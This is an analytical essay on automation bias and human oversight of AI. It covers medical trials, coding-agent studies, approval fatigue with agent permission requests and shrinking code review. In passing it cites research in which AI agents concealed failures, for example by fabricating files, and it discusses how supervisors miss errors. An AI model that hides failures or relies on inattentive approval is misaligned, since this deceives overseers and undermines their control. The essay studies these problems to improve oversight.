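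There is randomised evidence that doctors accept wrong answers from language models. *The unintended negative consequences of artificial intelligence use for psychologists* cites a controlled trial in which physicians using a recent model showed significant automation bias in their diagnoses when the model was wrong. *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations*, a randomised study of a system that makes suggestions while the doctor questions the patient, also reports a sign of overreliance.

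Other trials point away from automation bias. *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI* describes one from 2024 in which 50 physicians worked through written cases with or without access to a language model. Those with access had a median score of 76%, compared with 74% for those without, a difference that could easily be chance. The model alone scored 16 points higher than the physicians without access. The physicians with access were not accepting its answers too readily, since they gained almost nothing from a model that did better on the test than they did.

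These results may differ because of how the advice reached the doctor. A doctor who has to ask a model for help can form an opinion first, or not ask at all, which is harder when the model's diagnosis simply appears on the screen. This explanation is a guess, since the trials also differed in their cases, models and participants.

Evidence from ordinary practice is scarcer. *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* reports a randomised trial with real patients, some of whom used a chatbot as part of their care. If the specialists had copied the chatbot's assessments, their clinical notes should have differed from those written without it. A statistical classifier could barely distinguish the two sets, and the notes did not differ significantly on history-taking, examination, diagnosis, tests or treatment.

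The trial report describes this as compelling evidence that the doctors did not simply adopt the chatbot's output. The finding is reassuring about wholesale copying, but it is weaker evidence against automation bias. If the chatbot usually agreed with what a competent doctor would have written, the notes would look alike whether or not the doctor had thought independently. The bias would show up in the cases where the chatbot was wrong, and a comparison of all the notes could easily miss a small number of those.

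### Aids that help on average

An aid that causes some errors may still be worth using, because people also make mistakes without one and a good aid may prevent more errors than it causes. Skitka's results support this. Across all 100 events, people with the aid responded correctly to 88.7 and people without it to 83.7.

Large effects in opposite directions partly cancel out in the average. The unaided group's figures below for the six wrong instructions come from subtracting the other results from the total.

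| Experiment | What the aid did | Correct with the aid | Correct without it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skitka | right (88 events) | 94% | 82% |
| Skitka | silent (6 events) | 59% | 97% |
| Skitka | wrong (6 events) | 35% | about 100% |
| Manzey and colleagues | right (18 faults) | about 100% | 91% |
| Manzey and colleagues | wrong (1 fault) | 57% | 93% |
| Alberdi and colleagues | silent (unmarked cancers) | 21% | 46% |
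| Dratsch and colleagues, least experienced | right | 80% | not measured |
| Dratsch and colleagues, least experienced | wrong | 20% | not measured |

Whether an aid raises overall accuracy depends on how much it helps when it is right, how much it hurts when it fails, and how often it fails. The break-even point is

failure rate = gain when right ÷ (gain when right + loss when it fails)

In Skitka's experiment, the gain was about 13 percentage points and the average loss over the 12 failures was about 52. The aid would have broken even at a failure rate of 13 ÷ (13 + 52), or 20%, but it failed only 12% of the time, so it helped overall. For the diagnostic aid, the gain was 9 points and the loss was 36, which also gives 20%. The match is a coincidence, since one of those figures comes from 14 students and a single fault.

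*Decision-making efficiency with aided information* (Zhang, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) cites a similar estimate by Wickens and Stephen Dixon that people may do worse with an aid than without one once its reliability drops below 70–75%. No such threshold can hold for every task, because even a poor aid can help a lot when people can hardly do the job alone, while people who already do it almost perfectly have little to gain from a good one.

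In an experiment by Zhang and colleagues, students sorted shapes into near-circles and near-ellipses, either without help or with suggestions that were correct 82% or 50% of the time. The 82% suggestions helped with the harder shapes, but students tended to answer faster on their own when the shapes were easy. The 50% suggestions slowed students down overall, even though they could have ignored them.

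Zhang and colleagues excluded four of their 36 participants for scoring below 50% on hard shapes when the better aid was wrong, because they judged that these participants weren't engaged in the task. But a person who consistently follows a wrong aid will also score badly on those trials, so the exclusion may have removed the strongest cases of automation bias.

Counting correct answers also treats all errors as equally bad. In Skitka's experiment, the aid led to about 11 more correct responses on the events it handled properly and about six fewer on the others. If each error caused by the aid had done twice as much harm as an ordinary one, the aid would have made things worse overall. That ratio is plausible, because an ordinary slip might be pressing a button late, while following a wrong instruction might mean shutting down a healthy engine. But the aid's errors could equally be less harmful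 than ordinary ones, if they fell on trivial cases.

The manager's argument also sets a low standard for the supervisor. Skitka's aid was right 88% of the time, and the people using it were right 89% of the time. The aid failed on 12 events. Its users were there to catch those failures but caught fewer than half, while people without the aid handled almost all of the same events. If the aided group had done as well on those 12 while keeping its advantage on the rest, it would have scored about 95%.

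### Losing the skill

In the cases so far, people using an aid could have done the task correctly but did not pay enough attention to the evidence. They might also forget how to do the task, as Bainbridge feared plant operators would. The two problems can look the same while the aid is running. One way to tell them apart is to remove the aid and tell people it is gone. They should then perform about as well as they did before they had the aid if they had only stopped paying attention, but worse if they have lost the skill.

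In Manzey and colleagues' first experiment, students worked with an aid for three 40-minute blocks and then went back to working by hand. They diagnosed faults as accurately as they had at the start, and faster. Keeping the oxygen level stable during a fault was a separate skill. Students who had continued to control the system themselves got better at it with practice, while those whose aid had done it for them got slightly worse.

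The effect was weak, and two hours is a very short time to lose a skill, but the result suggests that the skills at risk are the ones people stop practising. The students kept checking most of the aid's diagnoses, which gave them practice in diagnosing, but the group with the most automated aid got no such practice in controlling the oxygen. Checking an answer therefore also maintains the ability to produce one, which a supervisor who only approves answers is likely to lose along with the habit of checking.

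In a 2025 paper, Krzysztof Budzyń and colleagues studied experienced doctors at Polish clinics that had introduced AI to highlight possible growths during colonoscopy, an examination of the bowel with a camera. The clinics still did some colonoscopies without the AI, and in those, doctors found precancerous growths in a smaller share of patients than they had before the clinics introduced it.

This is more worrying than a laboratory result, but it doesn't show that the doctors had lost a skill. The study was observational, so the patients examined without AI before and after its introduction may have differed in ways the researchers could not fully correct for. The doctors may also have got into the habit of waiting for a highlight on the screen, and so searched less actively when they worked without AI. Asking the same doctors to identify growths in still images, with plenty of time and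 no AI, would help to distinguish this habit from a lost skill, because they should do badly only if they have lost the skill.

Trainees may fail to acquire a skill rather than lose one. *Large language models in emergency medicine education* warns that students who use a model to get answers may not learn to list the possible diagnoses for themselves or to revise them as new information arrives. Much of the support for this comes from opinion articles and surveys. The review also cites experimental evidence that structured help from a model can improve diagnosis at the time, but this doesn't show whether students could later make the same diagnosis alone.

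## Supervision of language models and AI agents

In the medical trials, a language model gave an answer and a doctor decided what to do with it. An AI agent is a language model that can also act on its own answers, using software tools. It plans a step, carries it out, observes the result, and then plans the next step. The person who gives it a task can approve each action, interrupt when something looks wrong, or judge the finished work. Most of the evidence on how well people supervise agents comes from programming, where agents are most common.

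### Judging work that nobody watched

Unlike an officer on a ship's bridge, who is present for the voyage he supervises, a programmer who asks an agent for a new feature may come back after ten minutes to several hundred lines of code. She knows what she asked for, but she has to work out how the code works before she can tell whether it is right.

The agent takes too many steps for her to follow as it works. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) point out in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* that an agent produces plans, reasoning, commands and results faster than a person can review them. Errors are also hard to spot in the finished product. Wrong code is usually as neat as correct code, and Mitchell and colleagues cite studies in which people took a chatbot's fluent style, or the mere presence of citations, as a sign of accuracy.

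Supervisors of agents also often lack independent evidence. In the 1993 flight simulation, the gauges showed every engine fault that the automation missed. An agent's supervisor often has only what the agent produced, including its summary of what it did, and Mitchell and colleagues cite research in which agents concealed failures, for example by fabricating files. Asking the same agent whether its code is correct provides little independent evidence. Asking it to write tests is better because the computer runs them, but an agent that misread a requirement will probably repeat the mistake in its tests.

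Even so, programming is one of the easier fields to supervise. Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026), in *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems*, a report for the Australian government, note that a program can verify software automatically and that coding errors surface quickly. Assessing legal work takes a qualified practitioner, and there is no correct answer to check a long-range plan against. If people miss faults in an agent's code, they will probably do no better at checking its legal work or long-range plans.

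### Accepting a single answer

People also accept wrong answers to questions short enough to work out for themselves. *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial* (Shaw and Nave, 2026) reports three experiments with 1,372 people using an adapted Cognitive Reflection Test, a set of puzzles whose intuitive answer tends to be wrong. According to The Next Web's *Wharton researchers coined ‘cognitive surrender’*, participants with AI help accepted its correct answers 93% of the time and its wrong ones 80% of the time. They were also 11.7% more confident than people who worked without it.

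Shaw and Nave call this "cognitive surrender": adopting an AI's output with minimal scrutiny, so that it overrides both intuition and deliberation. The idea overlaps heavily with automation bias. The main difference is that a puzzle has no gauges to check the AI's answer against, so the only evidence a person can neglect is their own reasoning, and they have to solve the puzzle themselves to check the answer.

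The gap between 93% and 80% suggests that participants' checking caught few of the errors. It doesn't show how many people the AI misled, because many people get these puzzles wrong unaided, and some participants would have given the same wrong answer themselves. Letting the AI solve a puzzle that doesn't matter is also a reasonable way to save effort. Even the extra confidence could be justified on average, if people with the AI got more answers right. The experiments show that people readily use a model's answers in place of their own reasoning when little is at stake, but a programmer responsible for a payment system has more reason not to.

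### Six programs and a coding agent

In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) studied a setting closer to real work. Thirty-six people aged 19 to 35, all with at least basic knowledge of Python, completed six short programming tasks with a coding agent that wrote its code directly into the file. They could read and edit the code, run it on their own examples and question the agent. Each program had to pass automated checks before they could hand it over, and participants were told that these checks covered only basic functionality.

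The agent's code was correct in two of the six tasks. In another two, it had a defect that the automated checks did not detect. In the remaining two, the code failed the checks and a comment pointed out the problem. Participants did one task of each type, saw how their three programs had turned out, and then did a new task of each type.

One task was to add up members' charges, allowing for refunds and cancellations. The silent defect was that the code ignored refunds instead of subtracting them. Entering a charge and an equal refund would reveal this, because the total should be zero, but rerunning the supplied example might not.

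Participants fixed the silent defect in 10 of 36 tasks in the first round (27.8%) and 18 of 35 in the second (51.4%). They usually didn't know when they had missed it, and rated their confidence at 4 or 5 out of 5 for 34 of the 43 programs (79%) they handed over with the defect. In the first round, average confidence was 4.30 among people who had fixed the defect and 4.12 among those who had not, so a manager who asked them how sure they were would have learned almost nothing about whether the defect was fixed.

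Dissanayake and colleagues also traced what participants did before handing over each program. Their counts show where the 43 unsuccessful attempts broke down.

| What the participant did | Unresolved tasks |
|---|---|
| Ran only the compulsory checks | 6 |
| Made general checks, such as rerunning the example or asking the agent to check its code | 23 |
| Tested a specific risk, but not the one that mattered | 5 |
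| Produced evidence of the defect without recognising it | 5 |
| Recognised the defect but did not fix it | 4 |

Complacency fits the six people who ran only the compulsory checks, and perhaps many of the 23 who made general ones. It fits the other 14 less well, because they had thought about what could go wrong. Some of them also had the evidence on their screens, like the students who opened every reading on the simulated spacecraft and still accepted a false diagnosis.

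Lack of skill probably explains part of the problem. Self-described beginners resolved 16.7% of the silent defects, intermediate programmers 39.1% and advanced programmers 57.1%, though there were only six beginners and seven advanced programmers. Experience with AI agents made no measurable difference. Nobody did the tasks without the agent, so it is unclear how many participants would have made the same mistakes in code they wrote themselves. Skitka's flight experiment included a group that worked without the aid, so it is better evidence that the aid itself caused errors.

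Some participants may have decided that the tasks weren't worth much effort, and one said so. But half of the programs that passed the checks at the first attempt contained a hidden defect, so a few more minutes of checking had a good chance of being worthwhile if the requirements mattered at all. Participants couldn't have known that rate at the start, though their first-round results gave them a good indication of it.

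Participants recognised the defect in 54% of silent-defect tasks in the second round, up from 31% in the first, although they did not check more often. They went beyond the compulsory checks in about 92% of these tasks in the first round and 91% in the second. Practice may have helped, and so may suspicion, since one participant said the first results suggested there might be a trap. After every third task, participants received a full list of the errors they had missed, which few programmers get at work.

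### Signs that someone is really checking

Participants' ratings of how thoroughly they had checked were a better guide to whether they had caught a defect than their confidence was. The ratings averaged 4.14 for defects they caught and 3.49 for those they missed. The sixteen people who caught one silent defect and missed the other rated themselves an average of 0.93 points more thorough on the one they caught. However, participants gave these ratings after each task, and finding an error may make people feel that they were thorough.

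Participants spent an average of 10.8 minutes on tasks where they caught the defect and 5.8 minutes on tasks where they missed it. This doesn't necessarily mean they spent longer checking when they caught the defect, because some of the extra time may have gone to fixing it.

People who resolved a defect spent 62% of the task not typing, compared with 43% for those who failed to resolve one. They may have been reading the code or thinking about it. Software that measured diligence by keyboard activity would have rated them below the people who failed. Eye movements and heart measurements did not reliably distinguish the two groups.

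Dissanayake and colleagues also interviewed 12 regular users of AI tools, and their answers show why it is hard to tell from behaviour alone whether someone is complacent. One knew they weren't checking and called it "more of a discipline problem". Another said they might fail to check on a busy day without noticing. A third had checked the AI's work at first but stopped once it seemed to be doing a good job. All three would look the same in a log of keystrokes, but only a person who knows they aren't checking can decide to start when the task is important.

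### After a visible failure

Dissanayake and colleagues looked at silent defects that came after a failed check, which should put people on their guard. Participants resolved 12 of 24 (50%) when the defect was in the very next task, but only 1 of 11 (9.1%) when a task with correct code came in between. This suggests that people become more alert after a failure and less alert again after a single success.

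The evidence for this is thin. The 11 tasks came from only six people. The tasks also varied widely in difficulty, with participants resolving 75% of the defects in the easiest and 8% in the hardest, and different tasks fell at different points in the sequence. The gap between 50% and 9.1% remained after an adjustment for difficulty, but such an adjustment does little to make up for the small number of participants.

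The overall comparison also doesn't support the idea that a visible failure helps participants resolve later silent defects. They resolved 38.9% of the silent defects that came before the visible failure and 40% of those that came after it. (The second figure doesn't quite match the others, since 12 and 1 make 13 out of 35, or 37%.) This comparison isn't clean either, because half of the "before" tasks were in the second round, and every participant had already encountered a visible failure in the first.

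The 9.1% is also too low for the proposed explanation. If a failure makes people more careful and the effect wears off, their performance should return to its earlier level of around 39%, not fall to a quarter of that. Perhaps a correct result straight after a failure is especially reassuring because it suggests that the problem is over. Six unusually weak or tired participants would also produce the same number. Dissanayake and colleagues call the finding suggestive, which is about right. The 50% figure is more believable, partly because students on the simulated spacecraft also did better after they had seen their aid fail.

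### Approving one action at a time

Many agents ask permission before they run a command or change a file. This lets the supervisor stop a harmful action before it happens, but the supervisor may have to answer dozens of requests in an afternoon, nearly all of them harmless. Mitchell and colleagues call the result "approval fatigue", in which users stop paying close attention to what they approve.

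*Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (Anthropic, 2026) reports that users approved 97% of permission requests from Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. The company published this figure to justify replacing most of the requests with an automated check, so it had an interest in showing that human approval works badly.

An approval rate of 97% proves little by itself, because a perfect supervisor would also approve 97% of requests if that many were fine. Anthropic adds that the same users reject 39% of the plans that Claude Code presents before it starts work. This shows that they aren't approving everything out of habit. But people often reject a plan because they would prefer another approach, and they rarely have such preferences about how an agent lists the files in a folder. Reading plans carefully and commands quickly could be a sensible use of limited attention, as long as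 the agent sticks to the plan. Mitchell and colleagues cite a study in which experienced developers assumed that it would, treating the plan as a "faithful proxy" for what the agent would do.

An experiment gives clearer evidence, because the right answer was known. Anthropic had a research firm recruit 1,053 paid testers for a coding study. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not on what. Partway through each session, the text of one permission request was replaced with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more earlier requests.

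This is probably the best evidence so far that people who approve an agent's actions often aren't checking them. But the testers worked in an environment set up for the study, so none of their own files were at risk. Anthropic also doesn't report a comparison group of testers who knew to look for dangerous commands, so some of the 910 who approved may not have recognised one. Unless the number of earlier requests was assigned at random, the fall from 17% to 5% may partly reflect who got that far, since people who click quickly get through more requests.

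The result is also hard to interpret because data on how often testers refused harmless requests are missing. If they refused about 3% of them, the rate at which ordinary users refuse requests in general, their sensitivity (d′) was only about 0.8. They would then have barely distinguished the dangerous command from the rest, as one would expect of people who were hardly reading. If they refused almost no harmless requests, they may have been reading but requiring very strong evidence before they objected.

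Approval fatigue could explain the results, but so could the rare-target effect or distraction by the coding work. Sensible delegation doesn't explain them well, because someone who has decided that the requests aren't worth reading can switch them off. Many people do, and a quarter of interactive sessions start in a mode that skips the requests. Those users at least know that nobody is reading the commands, whereas a user who approves 50 in a row without looking leaves a record of 50 human approvals. That record could mislead an investigator as easily as the hourly plots on the Royal Majesty's chart could.

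### Experienced users

Users who approve fewer of an agent's actions do not necessarily supervise it less. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) reports that Claude Code users with fewer than 50 sessions let it run without any manual approval in about 20% of sessions, rising to more than 40% by 750 sessions. But more experienced users also interrupted it more often, in about 9% of turns (stretches of work that end when the agent finishes, asks a question or is interrupted), compared with about 5% for new users.

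Anthropic interprets this as a change of method, from approving every step to watching and intervening when needed. The most common reason for interrupting was to supply missing technical context or a correction (32%), which requires some idea of what the agent is doing. The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* takes a more sceptical view of the same data, stating in a heading that experienced users "don't intervene much more often". Both descriptions are accurate, because the interruption rate nearly doubled but rose by only four percentage points.

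The rise in interruptions may be weaker evidence of watchfulness than it seems. A new user can refuse a command when the agent asks for approval, but a user who has turned off these requests has to interrupt, so some of the extra interruptions may simply replace refusals. If experienced users also set longer tasks, they have more time to interrupt during each turn, and interruptions per hour could have fallen even as interruptions per turn rose.

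The experienced users are also unusually heavy users. The data cover people who joined after 19 September 2025, and Anthropic published the results five months later, so reaching 750 sessions took about five a day. These people may have trusted the tool more from the start, so experience didn't necessarily cause the difference between them and new users.

Interruption rates also reflect only the problems that people noticed. A supervisor who steps in whenever the agent makes a visible mistake could have a high interruption rate and still miss every error that is not obvious. To compare how well new and experienced users catch such errors, researchers would have to plant some in the agent's work and count how many each group finds.

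The results inside Anthropic look more like sensible delegation. Between August and December 2025, the agent's success rate on the staff's hardest tasks doubled, while the average number of human interventions per session fell from 5.4 to 3.3. Intervening less is reasonable when the system needs less help. However, Anthropic makes the agent, so its staff probably understand the agent's weaknesses better than most customers do.

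People had some involvement in 87% of the actions that AI agents took on the simplest tasks through Anthropic's public interface for developers, but in only 67% of those on the most complex tasks. A complex task can involve hundreds of steps, and approving them all may be impractical, so the gap looks more like a result of overload than of overconfidence. Anthropic also estimates that only 0.8% of the actions were irreversible, so people could in principle undo most mistakes once they spotted them. Anthropic's own model made these classifications, and the data would not always include a person's later check of the finished work.

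### A company that doubled its output

When an AI agent writes code, the person who checks it is often a colleague of the person who asked for it. In most software companies, a programmer submits a change as a "pull request" and somebody else reviews it before it becomes part of the product. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed this process at one company for 28 months, covering 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests. In June 2025, the company's chief technology officer told staff to use AI to double the number of completed pull requests per engineer within a year.

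By April 2026, the number of pull requests had grown to 3.1 times its level in early 2025, while the number of people reviewing them had grown only 1.5 times. The share of pull requests that received any human review fell from 89% to 68%, and the share in which a reviewer wrote a comment fell from about 39% to 21%. Throughout this period, reviewers approved about half of all pull requests without comment. The share that received an automated review rose from about 19% to 84%.

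The table converts the percentages into numbers of pull requests because percentages alone obscure what the reviewers were doing. The conversion assumes that the shares and the growth in volume cover the same period.

| For every 100 pull requests in early 2025 | Early 2025 | April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Total | 100 | 310 |
| A reviewer commented | 39 | 65 |
| Approved by a person without comment | about 50 | about 150 |
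| No human review | 11 | about 100 |

Reviewers commented on about 65 pull requests for every 39 before. There were also 1.5 times as many reviewers, so the same number of people commented on about 43, slightly more than before. He et al.'s own figures are consistent with this. The typical reviewer commented on about three pull requests a month throughout, while approvals without comments roughly doubled per reviewer.

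The reviewers seem to have been overloaded rather than complacent. Complacent reviewers would probably have commented on fewer pull requests than before, but these reviewers commented on no fewer and did about the same amount of careful work. Almost all the pull requests the agents added got a silent approval or no human review. The typical pull request also grew from 35 lines to 61, so smaller changes don't explain the silent approvals.

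He and colleagues found another sign that reviewers had not become lax about AI in particular. They compared pull requests by the same author in the same month, adjusting for size. Pull requests labelled as AI-written were no less likely to get a human review, drew about 9% more comments, and took about 20% longer to go from first review to approval. The company decides how to apply the label. AI may also have written the more complicated changes, so reviewers may have paid extra attention because the changes were difficult.

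The company may also have been right to review less. The share of pull requests that reversed an earlier change, a common sign that something had gone wrong, stayed flat or fell slightly. Developers were no more likely to follow AI-written code with a bug fix than with a new feature. If human review had been catching many serious faults, cutting it would probably have led to a visible rise in repairs. Some of the earlier review was probably unnecessary, or the automated reviews were catching what people used to catch.

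But somebody has to notice a fault before they can reverse it, and a silent defect, such as an ignored refund, could stay in the product for months. He and colleagues acknowledge that their measures miss unfixed defects, service failures and code that is slowly becoming harder to maintain. They rule out a sudden collapse in quality, but not a gradual decline. The study also covers only one company, which was unusually keen on AI and set no limits on what staff could spend on it, and developers chose when to start using the tools.

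### Does overseeing degrade the overseer?

Mitchell and colleagues argue that "oversight degrades the overseer". Agents can do costly or irreversible things, and nobody can test in advance every sequence of actions an agent might take, so someone has to supervise while it works. That person needs to stay attentive, understand what is going on and know the task well enough to spot a mistake. Extended use of AI wears down all of these abilities, they say, leaving the supervisor weakest in the rare cases that matter most. If they are right, giving reviewers more time by hiring more of them or slowing the agents down would not be enough.

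The claim that attention suffers has the best support. It fits decades of research on vigilance and the experiment with 1,053 testers, which Mitchell and colleagues don't rely on. But most of the vigilance research is on people watching dials or radar screens, so applying it to people reading an agent's plans is an inference. Plans are at least more varied than the jumps of a clock hand. Lost attention also tends to come back after a rest, whereas a forgotten skill would not. Mackworth's observers recovered after a half-hour break.

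The evidence on lost skill is weaker. Mitchell and colleagues cite a study in which people who wrote essays with a language model showed less connectivity between regions of the brain. They call this initial evidence, but it does little to show that supervising agents erodes people's ability to find mistakes, because the participants weren't supervising an agent and brain connectivity doesn't measure that ability. Their studies of developers show people taking shortcuts, such as assuming that code is correct because it passed its tests. Without an earlier measurement, these studies can't show that supervising made the developers worse. The colonoscopy study is stronger evidence of lost skill because it compared doctors' work before and after AI was introduced, though it has problems of its own.

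The rest of the argument relies mainly on Bainbridge and later research on industrial and aviation systems, and on the judgement that agents are similar enough to those systems for the findings to apply. That judgement is reasonable, since an agent leaves its supervisor in much the same position Bainbridge described, but it is still an inference from older findings.

The slogan also combines two separate causes. A programmer may lose skill because she no longer writes code, or attention because she spends her day approving an agent's work. Mitchell and colleagues treat the user and the supervisor as the same person, as they usually are with coding agents. But a supervisor who still wrote code by hand every morning might be tired by the end of the day without having any particular reason to forget how to program. Careful checking may even help preserve a skill, as it seemed to for the students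 who kept verifying the spacecraft's diagnoses.

The newer studies don't show supervisors getting steadily worse. Participants in the coding experiment caught more defects in the second round, experienced Claude Code users interrupted more often than new ones, and reviewers at the company that doubled its output still commented on as many pull requests as before. These results don't refute Mitchell and colleagues, because none of the studies measured skill over years, and the improvement in the coding experiment followed feedback that most supervisors never get.

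Mitchell and colleagues also warn of a possible feedback loop, which is more speculative. Developers often train models on signals of human approval. If tired supervisors approve whatever is easy to skim, training could favour agents whose plans are smooth, confident and hard to question, which would make supervision even worse. Mitchell and colleagues cite evidence that people prefer and trust models that flatter them, which makes the first half of the loop believable, but they don't point to an agent that training has changed in this way.

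They consider the objection that people will adapt, as people did to search engines. They reply that authorising an agent's actions is different from judging the pages a search engine returns, and that agents are changing too quickly for people to keep up. The second point is stronger, because a supervisor learns from experience where a system tends to fail, and that knowledge becomes less useful each time a new version fails in different places. But a new version may also fail less often, leaving the supervisor fewer errors to catch.

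Another objection is that better explanations and records of what the agent did would solve the problem. Mitchell and colleagues accept that these would help, but answer that an explanation is useful only if people read it attentively, and that people are short of attention. This seems right for long records of everything an agent did. It is less convincing for a short, well-chosen piece of evidence that a tired person could understand in seconds, such as a test showing that a charge and an equal refund don't cancel out.

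To test the main claim directly, researchers could give two groups of programmers the same faulty code to check without AI help. One group would then supervise agents for a year while the other kept writing code by hand, and both would be tested again after a good night's sleep. A larger decline among the supervisors would point to lost skill rather than fatigue. It would be hard to find an employer willing to keep the second group from using agents. At the company that He and colleagues studied, about 90% of pull requests carried the AI label by the end.

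## Trust in systems that seem predictable or human

A programmer who can't read everything an agent wrote will probably skip the parts she expects to be right, so how well she supervises it depends on how accurate her expectations are. Researchers usually discuss these expectations as trust.

### Calibrated trust

In their 2004 review *Trust in automation*, Lee and See defined trust as the attitude that an agent, either a machine or a person, will help someone achieve their goals when the outcome is uncertain and they have something to lose. Trust is calibrated when it matches what the system can do. Overtrust exceeds the system's capabilities, and distrust falls short of them.

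A supervisor's trust can match a system's overall reliability but do little to help her decide what to check. Suppose a program reads typed invoices correctly 99% of the time and handwritten ones 71% of the time, and she receives equal numbers of each. She correctly believes that the program is 85% reliable overall. If she has time to check 500 of 1,000 invoices, she will see about 75 of the 150 errors by picking invoices at random, and about 145 by checking only the handwritten ones.

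Lee and See call this kind of discrimination functional specificity, meaning that trust differs between a system's tasks or parts. They call it temporal specificity when trust follows changes in the system from one moment to the next. The Royal Majesty's officers lacked temporal specificity, because their trust in GPS suited its record over three and a half years but hardly changed when the lookouts reported lights that didn't fit the GPS position.

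They also use the term resolution for how much trust changes when capability changes. Trust has poor resolution when, for example, a supervisor is 80% confident in a system that is right half the time but only 85% confident in one that is nearly always right.

### Two meanings of "predictable"

A supervisor can only direct her checks well if she knows something about where the system fails. A predictable system should make this easier if people can tell in advance which cases it will get wrong. But people may also call a system predictable because it has become familiar and no longer surprises them, even if they can't tell where it will fail.

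In an invented example, an analyst has a language model summarize 100 company reports a month. Four of the summaries contain a wrong figure, and nothing about the reports shows which four. Each month she checks the 25 summaries she considers riskiest. Since she is guessing, she finds one of the four errors on average. After six months she knows the model's headings, tone and most common phrases. She now rates her understanding of it at 6 out of 7, up from 3 at the start, but she still finds only one error in four on average.

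Suppose another program writes stilted, odd summaries but gets a figure wrong only when a table in the report is split across two pages. The analyst might never feel comfortable with it, but once she noticed the pattern, she could find all four errors by checking the few reports with such tables.

She has some reason to feel familiar with the language model. If she predicts that every summary will be right, she is correct 96 times in 100, and each success seems to confirm that she understands the model. But she could make that prediction without knowing anything about where the model fails. To test whether she knows more, someone would have to ask her which summaries are wrong and compare her answers with chance.

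### Drivers who expected the car to brake

Victor, Tivesten and colleagues (2018), in *Automation Expectation Mismatch*, describe drivers who became familiar with a car without learning where it would fail. The researchers, who worked at Volvo Cars, had 106 of its employees supervise an automated car on a test track. It followed another car at about 70 km/h, steering and keeping its distance by itself. After half an hour, an obstacle, either a filled garbage bag or an inflatable car, came into view briefly on a curve, 14 seconds before the driver would reach it. The car in front later swerved round it, leaving the driver about three seconds to respond.

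In the first experiment, 30 drivers received only general instructions, and the car braked for the obstacle by itself. More than a third looked away from the road for over eight seconds at least once, and one was asleep when the obstacle appeared.

For the other 76 drivers, the car did not brake. They received a warning whenever they looked away for too long, which kept their eyes on the road much better. Sixty of them also learned in half an hour of training that the car did not detect objects lying on the road. Even so, 21 of the 76 (28%) hit the obstacle.

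Judging from the reported percentages, about 15 of the 21 drivers who crashed kept their eyes on the road throughout the last five seconds. Making drivers keep their hands on the wheel didn't help either, since nine of 30 crashed with that requirement and seven of 30 without it. In interviews, most of the drivers who crashed said they had trusted the car to deal with the obstacle, or had realized too late that it wouldn't.

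Victor and colleagues conclude that these drivers crashed because of what they expected, not where they were looking. That seems right for most of the crashes, but inattention probably contributed to some. In the third experiment, about six of the 16 drivers who crashed glanced away in the last five seconds, compared with about three of the 44 who did not crash. Around half of all the drivers who crashed said they hadn't noticed the obstacle before the car in front swerved, although their eyes had been on the road when it came into view. They had three seconds to notice the obstacle, wait for the car to react, and then react themselves.

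Trust ratings fit the explanation too. Drivers who crashed rated their trust in the car's ability to handle the situation at 6.2 out of 7, compared with 3.8 for those who avoided the obstacle. But they gave these ratings afterwards, so some may have cited trust to explain a crash, and others may have inferred from their own steering that they hadn't trusted the car.

The setting may have encouraged people to wait, because two researchers were in the car and some drivers thought hitting the object in a controlled test wouldn't be dangerous. Nobody drove the route by hand, so it isn't clear how many of the crashes the automation caused.

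Several drivers said they trusted the car because it had steadily kept its lane and its distance. Their trust lacked functional specificity, because they judged one of the car's abilities by its performance at another. Half an hour of smooth following is good evidence that a car can follow smoothly, but very weak evidence of what it will do when a garbage bag appears. More than a quarter of the drivers who had been through the training still acted as if the car would stop.

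Seeing the car make a mistake did not clearly protect drivers. In the second experiment, the car drifted into the next lane halfway through the drive, and six of the 16 drivers did nothing. Fifteen minutes later, five of the 16 hit the bag. The drift was evidence about how the car steers, not how it handles obstacles, so drivers had some excuse for not connecting the two, though one might have expected it to make them warier in general.

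DeGuzman (2019) found more encouraging results when drivers could predict the failures. Sixteen drivers learned to recognize the situations in which their car's automation would fail, then experienced both these failures and ones they could not have foreseen. Before the predictable failures, they changed how they monitored the road, and they put their hands on the wheel and took over sooner.

These results show that people act on their predictions when they can really predict what a system will do, but not how much the training helped, since every driver had it. The trained Volvo drivers knew about a general limitation and had to remember it within seconds, while DeGuzman's drivers could watch for a particular situation in advance. This may be why knowledge helped DeGuzman's drivers more, although the experiments differed in many other ways.

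### Guessing from a few answers

A driver can learn a short list of situations in which a car will fail, but nobody can write such a list for a language model because people use it for almost anything. Users have to see how it does on a few questions and guess how it will do on others.

Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan (2024), in *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?*, collected nearly 19,000 of these guesses. Each participant estimated how likely an unnamed language model was to answer a question correctly. They then saw its answer to a different question and could revise their estimate. The study used 79 sets of test questions, on subjects from law to arithmetic.

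With two randomly chosen questions, people usually kept their estimate. When they did revise it, a wrong answer tended to influence them more than a right one. In a statistical model fitted to the data, the chance of a revision was 46% after a wrong answer and 32% after a right one.

The researchers give an example in which a more capable model leads its users into more errors. Two models do arithmetic perfectly, and one of them can do nothing else. The other can also do multivariable calculus, but not single-variable calculus, which is easier. A user who sees it handle the advanced calculus may trust it with all of mathematics. With 100 questions of each type, the user gives the limited model only the 100 arithmetic questions and gets no errors, but gives the better model all 300 and gets 100 errors.

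Vafa and colleagues found real failures of this kind. One model, Llama-2, correctly answered a question about household saving but got a basic sum wrong. It also worked out a football player's position in one puzzle, then failed on another with almost the same wording. People who had seen the correct answer became more confident that the model would get the other question right.

Vafa and colleagues compared eight models by estimating what people would expect of each and scoring how well those expectations matched its answers. When misplaced trust and misplaced distrust counted equally, GPT-4 had the best score, 0.569 out of 1. When misplaced trust counted 99 times as much, GPT-4 had the worst score, 0.379, and the much weaker Alpaca had the best, 0.392. The researchers take this as a sign that larger models can create false confidence.

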